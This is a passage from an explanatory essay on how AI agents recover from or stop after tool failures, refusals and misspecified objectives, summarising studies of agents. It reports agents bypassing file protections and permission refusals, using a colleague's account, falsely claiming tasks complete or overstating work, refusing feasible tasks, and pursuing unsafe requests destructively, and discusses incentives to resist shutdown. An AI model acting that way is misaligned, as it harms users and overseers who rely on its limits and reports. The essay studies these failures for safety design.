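Chen and colleagues counted unsafe requests, such as attempts to obtain credentials or disable tests, even when the system refused them. All the unsafe requests they detected came after the agent had enough evidence to know that it needed help. This is partly because agents reached that point early, after 7.5 steps on average, and made about five times as many calls afterwards as before. Still, better diagnosis would not have prevented these requests, since the agents already had the information they needed to stop.

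Giving agents a tool for legitimately handing over the task, along with an instruction to use it for persistent problems, prevented most of the unsafe requests. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instruction. The benefit varied by model. Gemini 3.5 Flash made unsafe requests in 18.0% of runs without the tool, far more than any other model, and it accounted for 24 of the 29 runs that still included an unsafe request after the tool was added.

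Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small model, used the tool in only 19.7% of runs with a lasting barrier. The researchers added a monitor to its harness that detected combinations of errors that suggested a barrier and reminded the model to review what it could still do. On 102 new tasks, the monitor raised the share of blocked runs that ended in a handover from 16.3% to 42.5%. When the harness removed the barrier after each handover, the share of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on tasks without obstacles stayed about the same.

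*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between recognising an obstacle and acting on it. The researchers made tasks impossible, for example by asking an agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks. It also formally abandoned the task, gave the correct reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26 of those 54. Some of the other 28 may have failed only on a formality, so the agent did not necessarily press on in all of them.

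The hardest obstacles were those the agent discovered only during the work. On eleven new retail tasks with such obstacles, it never stopped properly, even with harnesses that the researchers had tuned to improve its behaviour. An agent that loses a tool halfway through a task is in much the same position.

### What to do after a refusal

If a system refuses an agent permission, the agent may look for another permitted way to reach the objective, but it should not try to bypass the refusal. It can check whether it asked for the wrong file or used the wrong account, continue with work that doesn't depend on the permission, and report who could grant it.

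Stopping at the first refusal would often be too early. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents on 89 tasks under three levels of security restrictions. The strictest level limited network access, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. The agents learned of these limits only when they ran into errors. Even at the strictest level, 82 tasks had a permitted solution, although the researchers had to write a new one for 32 of them because the standard solution no longer worked. The other seven tasks were impossible.

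All twelve agents did worse under the strictest restrictions. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, while its cost rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. The extra failures were mostly timeouts and wrong solutions rather than early stops. Seven tasks, 7.9% of the total, were impossible, so some of the lost success was unavoidable. The scoring also gave agents no credit for honestly abandoning an impossible task.

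A written rule can help, but not with every model. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each off partway and let one of three models continue as the agent. Another model played the user and simulated the results of tool calls. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a write-protected file. Without a written rule, the three models got around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. They may have taken the protection for a mistake, since nothing in their instructions mentioned it.

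The researchers then added a rule to the project's instructions against editing protected files or changing their permissions, and repeated the test. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer got around the protection in any session, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 sessions. In one of these, it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it.

The 13% result is enough to show that an organisation can't rely on written rules alone and should also enforce them outside the model. It doesn't estimate how often Kimi K3 breaks rules in ordinary use, because the test covered one rule, used simulated files and had a model as judge.

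### Leaving half-finished work in a safe state

A safe stop leaves the work in a state that does no further harm and that someone can take up again. The invoice agent only reads records, so this is easy. If it stops in the middle of a check, it puts that invoice back on the list of unchecked ones. An agent that changes things has more to do:

1. Start no new changes, and find out what happened to any request still in transit. If this is impossible, record the result as unknown.
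2. Finish a partial change if the remaining steps are few, permitted and affordable.
3. If the agent can't finish the change, undo it, provided that the agent made the change itself, has permission to reverse it, and nobody has relied on it since.
4. If the agent can't undo the change either, mark it where the next person will see it.
5. End any processes the agent started and give up temporary access.
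6. Check the final state and save a record of it.

Whether an agent can stop safely depends partly on how it worked before it lost tools, compute or context. Suppose a coding agent is renaming a function in 40 files and loses permission to write after 25. The program no longer works, because some files use the old name and others use the new one. The agent can't finish the change or undo it, because both require writing to the files. If it had worked on a separate copy, the main program would still run, and the agent could leave a note with the unfinished copy.

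Some actions can't be undone. Nobody can unsend an email, and reversing a payment is a new transaction that may need its own approval. An attempt to undo a mistake can also repeat it. In one of Lim and Neo's simulated sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro used a colleague's account to submit code for review. The user objected and asked whether the model could withdraw the submission or the user should do it later. The model withdrew it through the colleague's account again.

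An agent that can't finish a task shouldn't undo everything, because some of its work may still be good. If it has fixed a bug but can't run the tests, for example, it should keep the fix separate from the working program and mark it as untested.

### False reports of completion

An agent that stops safely can still mislead people about what it finished. It can fabricate an answer after a tool fault, or do real work and then exaggerate what it achieved.

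Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, studied false reports of completion using scripted two-step tasks, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants. After the first step, the model had to report the status of the unfinished task. The nine models falsely reported that it was complete in 6.2% of responses. When the researchers withdrew the tool for the second step and told the model that another system would handle it, the figure rose to 64.4%. The rate rose for all nine models, by 9 to 88 percentage points.

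The models may have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do. The reports would then be less dishonest but just as misleading, because nobody had notified the participants. A follow-up with eight models tested the two changes separately. Withdrawing the tool increased false reports of completion for every model, and giving the step to another system also increased them.

In a handover, someone else takes over the remaining work because the agent can't do it. The handover report should therefore state separately what the agent has finished, whether the whole task is finished, and who has agreed to do the rest.

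Asking the agent again may not correct a false report. Wang and colleagues repeated their question after 820 false claims of completion and got the same answer every time. In the retail tasks that Chen, Hayashi and colleagues studied, however, a neutral request to reconsider corrected 57.9% of wrong judgments about whether a task was possible and overturned only 2.5% of correct ones. The results may differ because the retail agents could gather more evidence before answering again. Asking an agent to look up a particular record is probably better than asking whether it is sure.

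False claims are also common in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of what the agents had done. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%) and three or more in 57.

They also examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the work. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place, so the user had not received the work. When users caught a mistake, sorting it out took 4.3 further messages from the user on average, and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time.

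A second model can find many false claims if it has the records and is told which kinds of error to look for. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that checks a report for the kinds of error they had found, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version of a program. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers gave the same model the same records and only asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7%, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

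Where possible, the harness should work out the status of a task from records instead of relying on the model to report it. The model may report a false status or none at all. In one simulation by Wang and colleagues, the harness ended a session whenever a status label was missing. Missing labels cut short 22.7% of sessions, while false claims of completion cut short 1.6%.

### Stopping too soon or asking too often

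An agent could avoid every false report of completion by refusing every task, so tests of stopping also need tasks that the agent can complete. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues used software to test changes to an agent's harness and keep the best version. When they chose versions only by how well the agent stopped on impossible tasks, its success on new, feasible retail tasks fell from 19 of 32 to 9 of 32. It stopped properly on 8 of 32 new impossible tasks, the same number as before.

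With selection for both abilities, the agent still completed 19 of the 32 feasible tasks and stopped properly on 10 of the 32 impossible ones. Each figure comes from a single run per task, so the rise from 8 to 10 means little. The fall from 19 to 9 is harder to dismiss, and it shows that a designer who measures only one kind of error can make the other worse.

The handover tool in *Knowing When to Stop* had a smaller drawback of this kind. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over because of a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls, and left the bug unrepaired. Terra's success rate on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

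Agents can also be too cautious about reporting that work is finished. In a customer-service test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra identified unfinished tasks correctly every time, but it reported finished tasks as complete only 48.1% of the time. These figures disregard a formatting error in its replies. Some of the finished tasks ended with a transfer to a human employee, and a model could reasonably hesitate to call the customer's problem solved in those cases. But if an agent often describes finished work as unfinished, its users have to check everything themselves.

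Answering an agent's question also takes an employee's time. Suppose that time is worth $5 and a wrong choice would cost the company $100. If the agent has a 3% chance of choosing wrongly, asking costs $5 to avoid an expected loss of $3, so the agent should decide for itself. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $10, so it should ask. This calculation applies only to choices within the agent's authority, and it leaves out the extra value of asking when the objective may be wrong.

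### A report on the 200 invoices

Agents tend to explain what went wrong better than what they have done. Chen, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 requests for help from agents. Nearly all fully described the obstacle, the help needed and the conditions for resuming work, but 35.7% did not fully describe the agent's own progress. Overall, 74.1% gave the recipient enough information to act. GPT-5.6 Terra rated its own requests higher than any other model's, although it couldn't see which model had written them.

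The invoice agent's report should therefore start with its progress. Some of the figures below are new to the example, and the report itself uses 20,000 tokens:

> The task is unfinished. The agent has checked 1,000 of 1,200 invoices, 700 through the bank connection and 300 against statements that the bank had emailed. It found 32 mismatches, and the attached list gives the evidence for each. It could not check the other 200 invoices, worth $310,000 in total, because the bank connection is down and the accounts mailbox has no statements for these payments. They may contain further mismatches. The goal is still to check all 1,200 invoices against bank records, and the agent changed only the source of the records for 300 of them. It made no payments or account changes. The head of accounts needs to decide how to proceed and has three options. The first is to send the missing statements or have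 the connection restored. The agent has 980,000 tokens left, enough for 192 checks and an updated report, and would need another 40,000 to check all 200. The second is to approve a comparison with the company's ledger, which is weaker evidence because the ledger can list payments that never left the bank. This would use 400,000 tokens and leave enough for 112 full checks and an updated report. The third is to accept the 1,000 results as the finished task. Until someone decides, the agent will do no further work on the 200 invoices. The results file marks each of them as unchecked, so work can resume from there.

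Before sending the report, the harness can compare the number of finished checks with the results file and confirm from the payment log that the agent paid nobody. It can also test the bank connection every hour with ordinary code, which uses no tokens.

The agent then has to wait for a decision, and it could mistake a question for one. In another scenario by Lim and Neo, the user only asked questions, but Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100 sessions, though some of these edits affected only comments or documentation. If the head of accounts replies, "Could the ledger tell us anything?", the agent should explain what the ledger could show and keep waiting.

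## When the stated objective was wrong from the start

Suppose a supplier bills the company twice for one delivery, under two invoice numbers, and the company pays both. The invoice agent finds a payment for each invoice, so it reports no mismatch. If the company wanted to find money it had paid by mistake, "report every mismatch" was a misspecified objective, meaning one that differs from what the people who set it wanted. Replacing the lost bank connection with emailed statements doesn't help, because the statements show both payments too.

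*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which includes being able to set new goals later. Recovery from a fault restores only the ability to achieve a goal and leaves the stated objective in place, even if it is wrong.

A wrong objective can also do direct harm. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete all customer records older than seven years, forgetting that a court has ordered it to keep some of them. Halfway through, the deletion tool stops working, leaving half of the records intact. An agent that is good at finding substitutes for lost tools will delete those as well.

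### When better recovery does harm

Let p be the probability that the stated objective is wrong. Completing the task is worth g if the objective is right and does harm h if it is wrong, and leaving the task unfinished is worth nothing. The expected value of completing it is:

(1 − p)g − ph

Better recovery makes completion more likely, so it helps only when this value is positive, which means:

p < g / (g + h)

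If g = 1 and h = 9, the threshold is 0.1. The last column of the table shows the effect of an improvement that raises the share of interrupted tasks an agent completes from 60% to 90%:

| Chance that the objective is wrong | Expected value of completing the task | Effect of the better recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.50 | +0.15 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −1.00 | −0.30 |

The calculation assumes that nobody notices the mistake in time, and that the agent recovers from faults equally well whether the objective is right or wrong. It also assumes that unfinished work does no harm, which would be false for a program with half its functions renamed.

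A further assumption is that interrupted tasks are no more likely than others to have a wrong objective. This is often false, because organisations set up permissions and approval steps partly to catch mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks have a wrong objective, and something blocks 30 of these but only 190 of the other 950. Then 30 of the 220 blocked tasks, or 13.6%, have a wrong objective, compared with 5% of all tasks. The company would be right to want good recovery if the rate among blocked tasks were also 5%, but at 13.6% it would be wrong to.

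### What a question is worth

Suppose that asking a person costs c and that the person would catch every wrong objective. The agent then completes only the right tasks, and the expected value is (1 − p)g − c. This beats proceeding without a question when:

c < ph

With p = 0.05 and h = 9, asking is worthwhile whenever the loss from asking is below 0.45, nearly half the value of a completed task. So asking can be worthwhile even where better recovery does more good than harm.

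Above the threshold, the agent shouldn't proceed without asking, so the alternative to asking is stopping. At p = 0.2, asking is better than stopping if the loss from asking is less than (1 − p)g = 0.8.

In the earlier example, asking would take $5 of the employee's time and prevent only a 3% chance of a $100 mistake, so it wasn't worthwhile. If there is also a 4% chance that the objective is wrong, which would also cost $100, and the employee would notice this when asked, the question saves about $7 on average and is worth asking.

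If people catch only a share q of wrong objectives, the limit on the cost falls to qph, so at q = 0.5 the 0.45 above becomes about 0.23. How many they catch depends largely on what the agent tells them. An employee who is asked "May I use another tool to finish the deletion?" is likely to say yes quickly. Asking "The remaining records include 400 from customers in an open court case. Should I delete them?" gives the employee a reason to reconsider the request.

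### How a loss exposes an omission

An omission from an objective can be almost harmless until resources run short. Suppose a company's server has ten free hours each night, which it can use for a hours of sales reports and b hours of backups. Both have diminishing returns, and their true value to the company is:

√a + √b

A company asks an agent to run reports that take six hours. It doesn't mention backups, because they have always run in the time left over. One night, a fault cuts the available time to six hours, so running all the reports would leave no time for the backups.

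| Free hours | Plan | Reports (a) | Backups (b) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stated objective achieved | 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 10 | Even split | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | Stated objective fully recovered | 6 | 0 | 2.45 |
| 6 | Stated objective only partly recovered | 4 | 2 | 3.41 |
| 6 | Even split | 3 | 3 | 3.46 |

Leaving backups out of the objective leaves the company worse off by 0.02 with ten hours and by 1.01 with six, about 45 times as much. The agent that fully recovers its objective also does worse than one that manages only four hours of reports, even though the first scores higher on the stated objective.

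*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this problem more generally. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. A robot pursues an objective that includes only some of these attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could still trade some of an omitted attribute for more of one in its objective.

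Their robot always runs more reports if it can, whereas the agent in the example stops at six hours of reports. With ten free hours, their robot would spend all ten on reports, for a true value of only 3.16. The agent's target therefore protects the backups while more than six hours are available. Once only six hours remain, the agent spends them all on reports, as the robot would.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can grow without limit if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable (formally, the feasible states above any given level of value form a compact set). Second, at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The server example doesn't meet the second condition, because the hours of backups can't fall below zero.

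*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) studies an idealised robot with unlimited time to optimise. According to the meta-review published by NeurIPS, the reviewers were mostly positive but had doubts about how well the paper applied to real settings. For an agent with a limited task, the useful part is the mechanism, in which a plan that achieves the stated objective takes resources from something the objective doesn't mention.

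The paper proposes two remedies, and both work in the example. An agent that leaves the omitted attributes unchanged would keep four hours for backups and use two for reports, giving a value of 3.41, close to the best possible 3.46. But the agent needs to know that the backups exist, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting a large, unknown set of attributes.

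The other remedy is for people to keep updating the objective so that it names whatever matters most at the time. After the full recovery, a seventh hour of reports would add 0.20 to the true value, while a first hour of backups would add 1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates can guarantee improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. A fault is a good time for an update because it can suddenly change what matters most.

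### A request as evidence of what someone wants

An agent can also allow for omissions when it interprets the objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a stated objective as evidence about what its designer wants, and interprets that evidence in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The objectives in the paper are reward functions, which give a robot points for what it does.

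"Inverse Reward Design" describes a robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. Its designer expects only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours dirt and never mentions lava. If the robot later meets lava and takes the reward function literally, it has no reason to avoid the lava.

With inverse reward design, the robot instead considers many possible true reward functions and asks how well each one explains the function the designer wrote. The method assumes that designers tend to write functions that work well in the situations they foresee:

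P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the resulting behaviour)

The expected reward here covers only the situations the designer foresaw. β (beta) measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward function.

Because the maps the designer foresaw contained no lava, a designer who hated lava and one who didn't mind it could have written the same reward function. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the stated reward, and it plans for the worst plausible case. If a path through lava is worth 8 points when lava is harmless and −2 when it isn't, and the way round is worth 6, the robot goes round. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general principle as favouring actions whose reward varies little across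 the plausible interpretations.

In simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues placed lava on 5% of the test map. Robots that used the method avoided it much more reliably than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no label for lava and saw only unfamiliar sensor readings. Both kinds of robot did worse when software had already classified every square as dirt, grass or target. The software sometimes classified lava as the target, which misled the robots that took the reward literally. The classification also made it harder for the robots that used the method to work out which reward functions fitted the behaviour the designer wanted.

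The request for six hours of reports can be read in the same way. A manager who cared far more about reports than backups might have made it, but so might one who cared about both equally, since the choice loses only 0.02 on a ten-hour night. The request is therefore almost no evidence of how to divide six hours. Faults often leave an agent with a request that is still clear but was written without the new conditions in mind.

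The method has drawbacks. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. The method also needs a list of possible reward functions that includes a good approximation of the true one. Such a list is much easier to write for a grid with four kinds of terrain than for a company.

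### When the model has learned a different goal

A model can fail to pursue its objective even when that objective is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns a goal that produces the right behaviour in training but the wrong behaviour in new conditions, though it remains just as competent.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. It had received rewards only for collecting coins, but going right had earned the same rewards and was apparently easier to learn.

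In another game by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, making chests scarce instead, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although most of the extra keys were useless.

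Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show in *Goal Misgeneralization* why pursuing the wrong goal competently can be worse than losing competence. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept losing points, even though it could see the score. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, which is better than the agent scored by following the wrong partner.

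Better planning doesn't fix a wrong objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a system's model of what is rewarding is biased, a more accurate model of the world can make it pursue the wrong goal more competently. Similarly, an agent that gets better at replanning after a fault can become more competent at pursuing a wrong objective.

Similar behaviour occurs in language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher ten examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknown values that it had to ask about. When they gave it a problem with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it often asked "What's 6?" before answering. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes language models trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The training data contained no errors, but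 the models learned to choose answers by position instead of correctness.

A model's behaviour in training doesn't always show which goal it has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a system trained on labels that are always correct. It might learn to give the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, and these differ only when the engineer would be wrong. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

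For an agent trained mostly on tasks with working tools, "finish the task" and "do what the user wants" would nearly always have led to the same actions. They lead to different actions when a fault leaves the agent no way to finish except one the user would forbid. A fault could plausibly expose a misgeneralised goal in this way, but the experiments above changed game levels and prompts, not the tools of a working agent. An agent that misbehaves after a fault may also have misunderstood the situation.

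More varied training can help. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a maze game, however, the agent kept relying on the reward's usual location until the researchers varied that location over quite a large area. By analogy, developers should train and test agents on tasks where a tool fails and the right response is to stop, but nobody can say in advance how many such tasks are enough. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict these effects from how an agent was trained. It compares over 100 training procedures, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and notes that researchers still know little about how successive stages of training shape an agent's goals.

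Checking each step as the agent works is unlikely to be enough to catch a wrong objective. An agent can carry out every step of an invoice check correctly even if the company needed a different check. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many actions before anyone detects it. Models that score individual reasoning steps have been useful mainly in mathematics, and the evidence doesn't show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

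### Does uncertainty make an agent defer to people?

Some researchers propose that agents should remain uncertain about their objectives. An agent that isn't sure its task is right, and believes a person knows better, has a reason to let that person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) makes this argument mathematically.

With the earlier values of g = 1, h = 9 and a 20% chance that the objective is wrong, proceeding is worth −1 and stopping is worth 0. Letting a well-informed person decide is worth 0.8, because the person allows the right tasks and stops the wrong ones. The agent therefore expects the best result from deferring to that person.

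Ryan Carey replied in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that this depends on the agent having a good enough model of what people want. If its designers make a mistake in that model, the agent may lose its reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey compares this problem to ones Soares and colleagues described in *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper on how to build systems that don't resist correction.

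An invented calculation shows how such a mistake can defeat deference. Suppose people order a stop in 99% of cases where the objective is wrong and, by mistake, in 5% of cases where it is right. The agent updates its estimate with Bayes' rule and continues if the chance of a wrong objective is still below the 10% threshold:

| Agent's estimate before the order to stop | Estimate after the order | What its calculation favours |
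|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | Stopping |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | Continuing |
| 0% | 0% | Continuing |

The overconfident agent in the second row treats the order as probably a mistake. In the third row, the designers left the true objective out of the possibilities the agent considers, so no evidence can correct its error. Inverse reward design has the same weakness, since it needs the true reward function, or something close to it, among the possibilities.

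Uncertainty is still useful despite this reply, because an agent whose model is roughly right can ask good questions and avoid risky plans when nobody is watching. But people should be able to stop an agent whether or not it agrees, since the reason they want to stop it may also be the reason it disagrees. Carey suggests relying on a small component that designers can verify. In a language-model agent, this could be ordinary code in the harness that ends the run on command.

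An unconditional stop can also do harm, because the person ordering it may be wrong. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) includes a scenario in which an AI system understands the intended objective better than its operator and refuses a command that would create a hazard. Designers can reduce this risk by making the stop safe to use. The company can resume a stopped deletion the next day, but it may never recover the deleted records. A stop command for an aircraft in flight has to switch it to a controller that can land it.

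A stop command also helps only if someone realises it is needed. Barrett and colleagues describe operators who believe a system pursues one objective when it actually pursues another, and whose tests can't distinguish the two. They treat this as a hazard even if every component works as designed, so checking for broken parts won't find it.

Language-model agents usually don't calculate probabilities over possible objectives. Whether they defer depends largely on their training and instructions, and training can go wrong too. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even when the intended objective is ordinary, the objective a system actually acquires can give it an incentive to avoid human override. This is another reason to put the stop outside the model.

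### Agents that pursue a bad request

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested what agents do with requests that they shouldn't carry out as written. They call the tendency to pursue a goal regardless of feasibility, safety or context "blind goal-directedness". Their 90 tasks ran on simulated desktop computers and covered three patterns, with 30 tasks each. A language model judged whether each agent intended to pursue the goal blindly, and whether it then carried out the undesired action. The table shows averages for nine models:

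| Pattern | Example | Intended to | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the context | Posting a file's text as a comment although it contains a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Guessing when a request is unclear | Running one of two scripts without reading it, which deletes every file | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Pursuing contradictory or impossible goals | "Protecting" confidential files by giving every user full access | 87.4% | 28.9% |
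| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Claude Opus 4 had the lowest overall rate of blind intentions, at 63.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 95.5%.

Among the other models, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B show most clearly that competence makes a bad goal more harmful. Both had blind intentions in 84.4% of tasks, but GPT-4.1 carried them out in 54.1% of tasks and Qwen2.5-7B in only 21.1%, because the smaller model was worse at using a computer.

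In one task, a user asked for a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition (disk space used as extra memory), far more than the disk could hold. When the graphical settings tool failed, agents switched to powerful terminal commands, which sometimes damaged the partition table so badly that the machine could no longer start. The tool's failure was a sign that the request made no sense, even though replacing a failed tool is normally a good way to recover.

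Instructions to consider the context and reflect before each step reduced the rate of blind intentions from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. But agents that recognised a problem didn't always act on it. In one run, o4-mini wrote that the requested file permissions were insecure and suggested safer ones, then set the insecure ones anyway. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the 20,000-gigabyte partition was unsafe and unrealistic on a 54-gigabyte disk, but continued because the user had asked for it.

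Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks through trial runs to make them reliably provoke the behaviour, so the 80.8% figure doesn't measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. They also compared the judge with human ratings on only 48 runs, all by GPT-4.1, although the two agreed 93.75% of the time. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models still sometimes kept going in the tests of impossible tasks described earlier, but those tests were too different to show whether the rate has fallen.

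### Checking the objective before recovering

Before it replaces a lost tool or moves resources around, an agent can look for signs that the objective needs a second look:

- **The obstacle may be a safeguard.** If the company's legal team had locked the customer records, the lock would be a reason to question the deletion.
- **The new plan takes something the old one left alone.** The six hours of reports now use the time for backups, so the agent should mention this before it starts.
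- **The request doesn't cover the new conditions.** Nobody said how to divide a six-hour night.
- **The result may not serve the likely purpose.** Two payments for the same delivery look like a mistake, even though each matches an invoice.

An agent that notices any of these signs can report them and ask about the objective, but it should not replace the objective with its own guess. The agent may have misread the purpose, and a model that has learned the wrong goal could use the same reasoning to justify pursuing that goal.

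Suppose the invoice agent finds two $900 invoices with the same delivery number while checking the emailed statements. It still counts both as matched, because the company asked for mismatches, but it adds a note: "The company appears to have paid twice for this delivery. Should the check include duplicate invoices?" It doesn't contact the supplier or claim a refund.

The answer could change how the company wants to use the agent's remaining tokens. If the company mainly wants its money back, searching all 1,200 invoices for repeated delivery numbers might find more of it than restoring the bank connection to check the last 200. The search doesn't need the bank connection, and ordinary code could do most of it with very few tokens.
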